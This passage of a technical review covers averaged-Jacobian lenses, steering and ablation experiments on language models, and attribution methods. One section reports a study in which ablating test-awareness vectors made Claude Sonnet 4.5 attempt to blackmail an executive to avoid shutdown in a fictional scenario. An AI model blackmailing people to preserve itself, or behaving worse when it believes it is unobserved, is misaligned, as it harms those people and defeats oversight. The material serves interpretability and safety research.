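A coordinate swap is therefore ordinary steering along $v_t - v_s$, with a strength that depends on the input (3 in the example). The swap does almost nothing if the activation contains neither concept, and it pushes toward the source if the target is already stronger.

This input-dependent strength is an advantage over a fixed coefficient because the edit is large where the model is using the source concept and small elsewhere. But the coordinates become unstable when the vectors are nearly parallel, which can happen with closely related concepts. The coordinates also depend on the vectors' lengths. Doubling $v_t$ makes the swap write twice as much of the target direction, so comparing swaps requires vectors of a common length.

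In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors at every token position, it answered "Rugby". In all three sizes of Claude tested, swapping J-lens vectors changed answers more often than swapping vectors from the other two lenses.

### What an average can lose

Averaging cancels effects that differ in sign across contexts. A direction that represents negation might push the model strongly toward "yes" on some questions and equally strongly toward "no" on others. Its mean effect on $m$ would be zero, so it would contribute nothing to the "yes" vector, even though it could change the answer to every one of them. This cancellation is useful to a researcher looking for one direction that works everywhere. But it is a problem for an auditor who ablates a J-lens vector and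 concludes that the concept no longer affects the model, because the concept could still act through directions whose effects vary with the context.

A few contexts can also dominate the mean. Suppose one entry of the Jacobian is 1 on 999 prompts and $-2{,}000$ on the last. The mean is about $-1$, which has the wrong sign for all but one prompt, while the median is 1. Gurnee and colleagues found that Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, but their tests with medians gave similar results. These tests don't rule the problem out, because they took medians only across prompts, after averaging over the positions within each prompt. Noise at a few positions in every prompt would have remained. They also tried excluding positions with unusually long activations, but this would miss noisy positions whose activations have ordinary length.

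Finally, ranking directions by the length of $\bar J v$ can mislead, as in the earlier Gemma-4-31B example. That model's final normalization shrinks some dimensions about 30 times more than others. Measured before normalization, a direction that moves one of these dimensions by 30 looks 30 times as strong as one that moves an ordinary dimension by 1, but it has no more effect on the logits. In a September 2026 analysis of the model, measuring before normalization made a few directions appear to account for nearly all the influence on the output. Leaving out eight dimensions removed most of the distortion.

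Measuring the change in the logits avoids this but has a milder version of the same problem. The strongest direction by that measure mostly added tiny amounts to the logits of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the text used for the analysis. The analysis therefore instead measured how much a push changes the probabilities of tokens the model might actually produce.

The vectors for individual tokens don't depend on a ranking, but the shrinking can still affect them. Gurnee and colleagues define J-lens vectors as the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. This formula omits $\Gamma$, which is harmless if the implementation has already folded $\Gamma$ into $W_U$. Otherwise, the omission can change a vector's direction. For example, with an unembedding row of $(1, 1)$, an identity Jacobian, and factors of 1 and $1/30$ in $\Gamma$, the vector is $(1,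 1)$ without $\Gamma$ and $(1, 0.03)$ with it, and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.73.

### Changing the backward pass

The noise in early layers has two possible explanations. Early activations may contain little that the model could put into words, or the J-lens may fail to find it. The blog post *R-lens* tests the latter by keeping the averaging and changing what goes into it. It borrows three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides a network's output among its inputs:

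1. In normalization, treat the divisor as a constant.
2. In the feed-forward activation function, treat the nonlinear factor as a constant, so that the function becomes a multiplication by a fixed number.
3. Where a feed-forward unit multiplies two quantities, give each of them half of the usual derivative.

The rules leave the model's outputs unchanged and add almost no computational overhead. Like Golden's detached Jacobian, they freeze normalization and gates, but the R-lens leaves attention as it is.

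The halving rule is the least obvious. Suppose both inputs to a product equal $x$, so the output is $x^2$. At $x = 2$, the output and the derivative are both 4. Multiplying the derivative by the input gives 8, twice the actual output. The rule halves the derivative to 2, so multiplying by the input gives 4. Across a chain of ten such units, ordinary derivatives would give 1,024 times as much weight as the halved ones. In a real model, this multiplication could let a few context-specific paths dominate the mean at early layers, where a push has the most units still to pass through.

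Like the detached Jacobian, the R-lens predicts the effect of a small push at a known context less accurately than the true gradient does. It can do better across contexts only if the true gradient generalizes badly from one context to others.

The R-lens recovered more than the J-lens in early layers. On "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the name "Jordan" from layer 4, and the J-lens only from layer 20. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

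*R-lens* used five kinds of test to measure how often the known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers. The R-lens beat the J-lens on every model except the smallest one in each of two architectures. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). Both lenses can use the same prompts and forward pass, as they do in the published collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, so the comparison isolates the effect of the backward rules well.

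The post also tested how ablating the directions affects accuracy on 30 two-step questions, sampling eight answers to each before and after the edit. On nearly all models, ablating R-lens vectors for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy much more than ablating J-lens vectors. This supports the claim that the J-lens had missed something real. However, ablation changes an activation more when the activation has a larger component along the vector, so some of the extra loss of accuracy could come from the size of the edit. The experiment also doesn't test whether adding an R-lens vector would steer a model better than adding a J-lens vector.

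### Separate Jacobians for groups of activations

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address the noisy positions directly. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a mean Jacobian $J_k$ for each cluster. The final matrix is a weighted combination:

$$J^{++} = \sum_k w_k J_k .$$

The ordinary J-lens has the same form, with each $w_k$ equal to the share of positions in cluster $k$. The J++ lens learns the weights instead, which in practice mostly removes clusters that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious recurring tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it recovers the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present this as an early result from work in progress.

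For steering, it matters why a cluster was discarded. Suppose three clusters contain 50%, 30% and 20% of positions, and a direction's mean effects in them are 1, 1.2 and $-6$. The overall mean is $-0.34$. Dropping the last cluster and rescaling the weights gives about 1.1, which describes the other 80% of positions much better. If the $-6$ was numerical noise, dropping it removes no real information. If it was the model's true response, a push along the direction will still have the opposite effect on 20% of positions, and the J++ lens will not show this.

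Ayonrinde and Lindsey chose a single linear map so that the J++ lens could replace the J-lens in existing code. They could instead have kept the $J_k$ separate and used the one for the current activation's cluster. A direction could then reverse where the model's response reverses, but there would no longer be one direction for all contexts.

### Averaging within one relation

Earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues (2023) avoided much of the variation between contexts by using contexts in which the model does the same task. They used Jacobians to build a separate linear map for each relation between a subject and an object. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a map from musicians to their instruments, which produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis".

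The construction follows from the first-order expansion. Let $F(s)$ be the model's representation of the object when the subject's representation is $s$. Expanding around each example $s_i$ and averaging gives

$$F(s) \approx Ws + b, \qquad W = \tfrac1n\sum_i J(s_i), \qquad b = \tfrac1n\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J(s_i)s_i\big).$$

All the examples share a relation, so $D(x)$ should be smaller than it is across arbitrary text, and a few examples may be enough. This also makes the map narrow, as there is no reason to expect one fitted to musicians and instruments to work for countries and capitals. The J-lens instead averages over text in which "Miles Davis" plays many roles, so it mostly loses the step from the musician to the trumpet and keeps the model's general tendency to mention the musician.

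### Averaging squared gradients

Another way to avoid cancellation is to remove the signs before averaging. For a function $f$ with gradient $g(x)$, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the matrix

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,g(x)^\top\big] = \bar g\,\bar g^\top + \text{Cov}(g).$$

For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top G v$ is the mean of $(g(x)\cdot v)^2$, so the top eigenvector of $G$ is the direction along which $f$ responds most strongly, regardless of sign. This eigenvector is close to the direction of $\bar g$ when the gradients agree, because their covariance is then small, but it can be completely different from $\bar g$ when they disagree.

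For example, two contexts with gradients $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have a mean gradient of $(1, 0)$, and a unit push along it raises $f$ by 1 in both contexts. The AGOP has entries 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is $(0, 1)$. A unit push along that direction changes $f$ by 3 in one context and $-3$ in the other, so it has a large effect in each context but can't steer both the same way. The AGOP fits the objective from the earlier discussion of universal adversarial perturbations, where any strong response counts as a success.

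Steering methods based on the AGOP mostly avoid this problem by taking gradients of a different function. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) builds on a method that starts with 400 general statements. Half of them have a prefix that brings out a concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage. The method trains a small predictor, called a recursive feature machine, to detect from an activation whether the prefix was present. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the predictor's AGOP.

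This method uses gradients of the predictor, not the language model. Like concept activation vectors, they describe how to detect the concept. Only steering can show whether adding the vector makes the model express it.

The benchmark has 512 concepts, covering fears, places that people love, personas, experts and moods. The earlier version of the method always took activations from the same template token near the end of the prompt, and it successfully steered Llama-3.1-8B on 49.3% of concepts. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose the token at each layer with the most attention to the prefix. This change alone raised the success rate to 78.2%. They also replaced the predictor's yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention to the prefix, and steered only at layers where that attention was significantly high. With all three changes, steering worked on about 95% of concepts.

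Switching from one template token to another raised the success rate for fears from 10.3% to 74.5%, but lowered it for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%. So if a concept seems impossible to steer, a vector from a different token position may work.

Little of this improvement is specific to the AGOP. Davarmanesh and colleagues found similar gains from choosing tokens by attention with linear regression, logistic regression, principal components and differences of means. The experiments show that the source of the activations matters a lot, but they give much less reason to prefer squared gradients to a simpler summary of the same activations.

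## How often averaged-Jacobian interventions succeed

Averaging removes much of what is specific to any one prompt, but only intervening on new prompts can show whether the remaining directions control a model. The success of these interventions depends heavily on the task. J-lens vectors almost always make a model favor a particular word. They change a hidden step in the model's reasoning on 54% to 70% of questions, depending on the model. When the same swap has to work for several different questions, it succeeds about 40% of the time. That rate ranges from nearly 90% to zero depending on the kind of concept.

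### Promoting a single word

The easiest test to pass is whether adding a word's J-lens vector to the activations makes the model favor that word. Murphy and Brostow tested this in open models on 16 held-out passages. They added the vector at every position after roughly the first 16 tokens, scaled to the median activation length at that layer. In 18 of 19 models, the steered word ranked first for 92% to 100% of the words tested. The test is lenient because a vector of that length turns a perpendicular activation of median length by 45 degrees, and the word doesn't have to fit the passage.

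The side effects are more informative. To first order, steering toward a word $s$ should change the logit of any other word $t$ by

$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{\alpha r}{\sigma}\, v_t\cdot\hat v_s ,$$

where $r$ is the median activation length and $\sigma$ is the divisor in the final normalization. If the "puppy" vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the "dog" direction and the "carburetor" vector has one of 0.1, steering toward "dog" should raise "puppy" six times as much as "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow compared such predictions with the measured changes, after subtracting the average change for each push and for each word. The mean rank correlation was 0.70. So the derivative put the side effects in roughly the right order even for a very large push, although a rank correlation can't show whether it got their sizes right.

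Murphy and Brostow also moved vectors from one model to another. They fitted a rotation from the J-lens vectors of each of four language models, three of them text-only, to those of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images. They then rotated the vectors for words they had left out of the fit. Adding the "elephant" vector minus the "dog" vector to the image positions of a dog photo made Qwen3-VL report an elephant. Across 24 pairs of objects, the rotated vectors from all four models worked on 87% of tests (91% for the three text-only models), compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own vectors.

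Part of this effect came from the vector making the new word more likely regardless of the image. The same kind of difference vector made the model name the new object on 38% of photos of something unrelated to either object, and on 26% of plain gray images. Both rates are far below 87%, so the vector worked much better when the image contained the object it was meant to replace.

### Changing a reported choice

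In Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran harder tests. They extended the soccer-to-rugby swap to 14 categories, each time exchanging the item Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have named for a random alternative from the same category. They excluded alternatives already among the model's ten most likely answers.

On 88% of trials, the swap moved the alternative answer into the top five. The model's answer changed less often, because an alternative can be in the top five without ranking first. A high rate is unsurprising, because the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is defined as the direction that makes "Rugby" more likely on average.

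A second experiment tested whether a vector can make a word available without making the model write it immediately. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that it might have an implanted thought, injected one J-lens vector into the user's message, and asked what the model detected. The model named the injected concept on most trials. For example, injecting "lightning" made it report lightning at the right point in its reply but didn't make it write the word earlier.

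The model's reports depended on attention carrying the concept forward from the user's message. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-lens directions between positions, the reporting rate fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it.

### Changing an unspoken step

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer to "6".

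Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing a random replacement from the same category each time. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These rates are more impressive than the 88% for reported choices because the criterion is stricter and because the "ant" vector is defined only as the direction that makes "ant" more likely on average, with no reference to "6". The swap works only if later layers use "ant" as they would have used "spider".

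Successful swaps may have another explanation, however. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains assessments that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The output vector for "Paris" might be close to the one for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. The model could then find "France" and "capital city" in parallel and add them, with no intermediate step. In that case, swapping "France" for another country would partly swap the answer itself.

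Anthropic addressed this with a follow-up experiment that compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. If the intermediate's vector worked only because it contained some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. Nanda finds this persuasive for the Claude models, but got a different result in a replication on another model, described below.

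Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether any vector for the concept would have worked as well. They built concept vectors from average activations, without using the J-lens. They then split each vector into its best approximation by a small number of J-lens vectors (16 for reported choices and 25 for two-step questions) and a remainder, which held roughly 85% to 94% of the variance. In another version, they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their unedited values, so that later layers couldn't rebuild the concept in those coordinates.

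| What the swap exchanged | Reported choice: target in top five | Two-step question: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The two-step column comes from a separate set of 90 prompts, so its first entry is 60% rather than 70%. The remainder alone still changed more than a quarter of those answers. Most of that effect went through the J-lens coordinates, since holding them fixed cut the rate to 6%.

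One objection is that the split favors the J-lens. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out that we should expect the lens to pick out vectors with large effects inside the model, so the finding that these vectors are unusually influential partly reflects how researchers chose them. This matters most for reported choices, where the lens selects directions by their effect on the same word that the test scores, and less for two-step questions, where the test scores a different word.

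### The same swap under different questions

A two-step trial tests each swap on a single question. To test transfer more directly, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions about one subject. For example, they replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. If later layers use the vector as a general representation of the country, all the answers should change to fit China.

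The experiment used countries, months, animals and number words, with four question templates for each category, or 16 in total. Each category had four items, giving 12 ordered pairs to swap and $16 \times 12 = 192$ trials. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely output in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

Success varied by category, from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none of 48 for number words, so the overall rate of 40% describes neither group well. Each of the 12 country swaps was tested with four questions, and the six failures could have affected at most six swaps. At least half of the country swaps therefore worked under all four questions, which is good evidence of control across that small set of questions.

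Failures were concentrated where the source concept was only weakly present before the intervention. Gurnee and colleagues measured this presence as "workspace loading", the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the concept and answer positions. Loading was highest for countries and lowest for number words, and it predicted success well.

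Part of this relationship follows from how a swap works. Its strength equals the difference between the activation's coordinates along the two concept vectors. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, the strength is 0.2, and doubling the swap raises it to 0.4. So a swap with a low loading could fail because the model isn't using that vector to represent the concept, or because the edit is too small to matter. The 25 additional successes at double strength show that the edit was too small in some trials. Repeating the experiment with an edit of the same length in every trial would help separate the two explanations.

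Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the number failures. The model may compute with small integers outside the part of its activations that the J-lens can describe. Or it may represent them within that part, but along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the corresponding number tokens. Both explanations predict a low loading, so measuring the loading can't distinguish them. The second would reflect a broader limit of the lens, which has one vector per token, while the model's concepts need not correspond to tokens.

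Another of their experiments shows that vectors for number tokens do work in some tasks. When they asked the model how many characters a line of text contained, it answered 46. After they swapped the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count instead, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Answers to both questions reliably followed the swap across 11 passages. This counts against a general mismatch between number tokens and the model's internal representation of numbers, though small numbers written as words could still be an exception.

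### Concepts that are readable but idle

A concept can appear clearly in the J-lens while a swap has no effect on what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped the vector for that language with another one. With a Spanish passage and a swap from Spanish to French, the results depended on the question:

- Asked which language the passage was in, the model said French.
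- Asked for a famous author in that language, it changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
- Asked to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage switched languages partway through, it still noticed an inserted French sentence.

Across eight passages, the swap changed answers about the language or about facts that depended on it on essentially every trial. It had little effect on continuation or on the detection of a language switch. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so no one could have predicted from the readout alone which tasks the swap would affect.

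Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. However, they applied the swap only to the question's tokens and left the passage unedited, so the model could still use the passage's Spanish words directly to continue the text. The experiment therefore shows that continuation doesn't depend on the language vector at the question's positions, but it doesn't rule out that continuation depends on that vector elsewhere.

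The line-length experiment also had a null result, but it needs a different interpretation. When the model had to continue a passage and break its lines at the right width, swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. Number tokens were almost entirely absent from the J-lens in this task, so the swap changed almost nothing and would have failed however the model keeps track of the width. The result shows that the count isn't in those vectors during this task. This differs from the language result, where a vector was present but swapping it had no effect.

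A vector's role can also change between layers. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the Anthropic study, suggested a test in which the model has to avoid the obvious answer. Anthropic ran it with passages that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France, and told the model either to name the concept or to avoid it. Dehaene and Naccache report that ablating the concept's vector in later layers made the model less likely to produce the word under either instruction. Ablating it in earlier layers barely affected naming but made failures to avoid the concept about five times as common, the opposite of the effect in later layers.

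Removing many J-lens vectors at once shows more broadly which tasks depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the strongest version of this intervention hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a text. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and performance on translation and summarization fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. J-lens interventions may therefore control a model less when it reasons in writing than when it must hold the same steps internally.

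The study's most safety-relevant intervention involved written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. They ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. With these vectors ablated, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7%).

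Nanda is wary of this result because the ablation might only stop the model from writing those words. Once a model has written that the scenario looks like a test, the rest of its output can depend on that sentence. Banning the words from the output might therefore have a similar effect without changing what the model recognized internally.

Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test. There were about 52 such runs out of 180. At a blackmail rate of 7%, roughly four of them should have included blackmail, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2% if the runs were independent. This gives Nanda's view some support, but runs in which the model happened not to mention a test may differ from those in which the ablation prevented it.

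### Replication on a Qwen model

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, computed a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages and repeated several of the experiments. Swaps of reported choices had a weak but positive effect. Interventions on cross-language questions replicated well, but those on rhyming and arithmetic failed. Nanda says errors in the replication or the weaker model could explain the failures.

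The most important difference was on the two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate concept had some effect but swapping the answer always had a larger one. Nanda thinks this happened because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may have a simple linear relationship. If so, the replication is only weak evidence against the Claude result, though it doesn't independently support it either. A better test would use questions where the answer's vector can't be predicted from the intermediate concept's vector.

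The team also found an intervention using some Chinese tokens, meaning roughly "what does this mean", that appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognized the pun. When the team pushed against these tokens' vectors, the model listed the nutritional benefits of eggs instead. Across puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay, such pushes made the model less likely to recognize the kind of text it was given. The team tested only two prompts of each kind, chosen because the tokens were prominent there, and used the largest push for each prompt that left the model coherent. Pushing at a single position didn't work, and ablation was largely ineffective.

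Nanda's commentary suggests why ablation might fail where a push succeeds. A J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, and this error probably matters more for interventions than for readouts. Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the activation contains one unit of the true concept. Ablating the J-lens vector removes 0.64 of that unit and leaves 0.36. A push of 1.25 against the J-lens vector removes the whole unit, but it also adds 0.75 units in an unrelated direction. Increasing the strength to compensate for an inaccurate vector therefore causes more side effects.

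### A vision adapter that steers one model and not three others

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to text-only language models by training only a small network between them. For the largest model, GLM-5.2 (743 billion parameters), they computed J-lens vectors by averaging over 23 images. They then added the "cat" vector at the image positions that showed a dog. The added vector was one fifth as long as the average activation at those positions.

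The experiment covered 12 images at two layers each, giving 24 cases. The logit for "cat" overtook the one for "dog" in 22 to 24 of them, and the model's written answers changed to "cat". The intervention also worked from cat to dog, with other objects, and with a different wording of the question. At the same strength, a random vector, the output vector for "cat", and the difference between average cat and dog activations each succeeded in at most one of the 24 cases. Adding the "cat" vector to the words of the question instead of the image never worked.

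The intervention was also fairly specific, since the steered model still reported the animal's color correctly in 11 of 12 cases. This is better evidence of control than the change in logits alone. Lee and colleagues treat changes in the written answer as the more conservative measure because even random directions can make one logit overtake another on images where the two start close together.

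In the same tests on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering changed at most 1 of 12 cases at any strength. These models had identified the animals correctly before steering, so their ordinary performance did not predict the failure. Lee and colleagues also tried Jacobian directions specific to each image or position, which strengthened steering in GLM but still failed in the Qwen3 models. Averaging over the wrong contexts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

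It is unclear whether only very large models respond to these directions. Lee and colleagues explicitly decline to make a claim about scale, and the Qwen3 models also belonged to a different family and had adapters trained on a different reinforcement learning task. Qwen3-VL-2B is smaller than all three of these models, yet Murphy and Brostow found that its own J-lens vectors changed the reported object on 99% of tests. However, its developers trained it on images and text together, and Murphy and Brostow intervened at the end of its image encoder instead of inside the language model. Either difference might matter more than size.

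### Removing a false answer in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested ablation on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They wrote five prompts for each of 25 facts, each presenting the same falsehood in a different way. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly. In 25 of those 29 cases, the correct word was among the top ten J-lens readouts in the later layers. Most of the 25 came from prompts that assumed the falsehood while asking about something else, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France.

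Davide and Collovà then ablated the J-lens vector of the false word at every position in those layers and had two people judge the new answers without knowing which intervention had produced them. The ablation corrected 11 of the 25 answers, partly corrected 5, left 6 unchanged and made 3 worse. Ablating a random direction or the vector of an unrelated word corrected none. Ablating the vector of the correct word changed 12 outputs but also corrected none. The effect was therefore specific to the false word and not just a result of disturbing the model.

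But the averaged Jacobian wasn't necessary for it. When Davide and Collovà ablated the false word's plain output vector, an automatic check found the correct word in 12 answers, compared with 13 for the J-lens vector. Nine of the new answers were identical under the two methods. This makes sense because the intervention was between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, where J-lens vectors and output vectors tend to be similar. In GLM, by contrast, the output vector for "cat" almost never worked at the strength where the J-lens vector nearly always did.

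Another check suggests that the ablation may mostly prevent the model from saying a word. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, ablating the correct word's vector removed that word from 99 of the answers. The rest of the sentence often stayed intact, as when the model wrote that an "Italian artist named Italian painter" had painted the Mona Lisa. The ablation could have produced the 11 corrections in a similar way, by blocking the false word so that the model gave its next-best answer. Comparing the ablation with a ban on the false word in the output would show whether the ablation does anything more.

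## Choosing where to intervene with attribution scores

The interventions so far mostly changed the residual stream directly, but a researcher can also change the individual components that write to it. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons and 1,024 attention heads, too many to test one at a time on every prompt. An attribution score estimates how much one component contributed to one output, and a single backward pass can score every component. The components that score highest on one prompt are useful for steering only if they also control the model's behavior on other prompts.

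### Three ways to score a component

The simplest score is gradient times activation. For a neuron with activation $a$, it is

$$a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

which is the first-order estimate of how much $m$ would fall if we set the neuron to zero. If a neuron has an activation of 4 on the snake question and a derivative of 0.25, its score is 1, so switching it off should lower $m$ from $-3$ to $-4$.

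Activation patching measures an effect instead of estimating it. We run the model on a source prompt, such as "Do cats have eyelids?", and then on the snake question with one component's activation replaced by its value from the source prompt. Each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{target}})\,\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{target}} .$$

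If the source activation is zero, this is gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares an input $x$ with a chosen baseline $\tilde x$. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - \tilde x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\tilde x + t(x-\tilde x))}{\partial x_j}\,dt .$$

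Integrated gradients scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is the baseline, while gradient times activation scores may not. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the output is 6, but gradient times activation gives 6 to each input, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each input 3, the same split that the R-lens gets by halving derivatives.

### A zero gradient with a large effect

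Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which equals $x$ when $x < 1$ and 1 otherwise. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Attribution patching gives a different wrong estimate depending on which run supplies the gradient. Moving from 2 to 0 has an estimated effect of 0 and a true effect of $-1$, while moving from 0 to 2 has an estimated effect of 2 and a true effect of 1.

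The zero gradient could come from saturation, such as an attention weight already close to 100%, or from two effects that cancel. The same function can be written as $x - \max(0,\, x-1)$, which describes a component that raises the output directly while a later unit subtracts everything above 1. When $x$ is above 1, small changes cancel exactly, but a large enough decrease switches the later unit off.

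Underestimates do more harm than overestimates because researchers usually run real interventions only on a short list of high-scoring components. They will notice an overestimate, but they will never test a component whose score is near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, and changed the method to address both. They also give a way to bound the probability that the corrected method has missed an important component. Even the uncorrected method significantly outperformed the other fast approximations they tried.

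*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. The method scores all attention heads with attribution patching, uses a reliability score to flag suspicious estimates, and adds a curvature term only to those. This term would make the estimate exact if $f$ were $x - x^2/4$, which also rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. It would not change the estimate for the function with a sharp corner, because the second derivative is zero at both ends. Real models have smoother functions, but a strongly saturated component has little curvature as well as little slope, so a correction computed there can still miss the effect.

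Integrated gradients gives the correct effect in this example because it also samples the part of the path where the slope is 1. From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with a sum over a few points. With five evenly spaced points that include only one end of the path, the estimate is 1.2 if that end is the baseline and 0.8 if it is the input.

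The score also depends on the baseline, because it equals $f(2) - f(\tilde x)$. It is 1 from a baseline of 0, 0.5 from a baseline of 0.5, and 0 from a baseline of 1. Each score correctly measures the change from its own baseline. A zero activation means "off" for many neurons, but a model may never produce an all-zero token vector, and its behavior on one may be a poor guide to its behavior on ordinary text.

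As with Golden's detached Jacobian, a score that is exact on the snake question can still be wrong for a question about Paris.

### What a component writes and how active it is

A neuron's weights fix the vector $w$ that it writes, and only its activation $a(x)$ changes with the context. The neuron adds $a(x)\,w$ to the residual stream, so its gradient times activation is

$$a(x)\,\big(g(x)\cdot w\big),$$

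where $g(x)$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the residual stream at that point. Steering along $w$ with strength $\alpha$ changes $m$ by about $\alpha\, g(x)\cdot w$, and the neuron's own activation doesn't appear in this formula.

The table shows three made-up neurons, each with an output vector of length one, on two questions. The slope is $g(x)\cdot w$, and the score is the activation times the slope.

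| Neuron | Question 1: activation, slope, score | Question 2: activation, slope, score | Effect of a push of length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0.1, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0 | +0.5 and +0.5 |
| B | 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0, 1.0, 0 | +5 and +5 |
| C | 2, 0.8, 1.6 | 2, −0.8, −1.6 | +4 and −4 |

On question 1, neuron C has the highest score and neuron B the lowest. But B is the only one that gives strong control on both questions, and it scores zero on question 2 only because it is inactive there. To choose a vector to add, a researcher should therefore rank neurons by slope and check whether the slope keeps its sign on other inputs. To choose a neuron to ablate, the researcher should use the score itself, since ablating B on question 2 would do nothing when B is already inactive.

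A neuron's direction is global in that it is the same vector in every context, but this alone doesn't give it global control. C's vector is as constant as B's, yet it pushes the two answers in opposite directions.

Attention heads are harder to reuse. A head's weights confine its output to a subspace, but the direction within that subspace changes with the input, so a high attribution score doesn't provide a fixed vector to intervene with.

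### How consistent neurons are

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Researchers had long considered neurons a poor place to intervene because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

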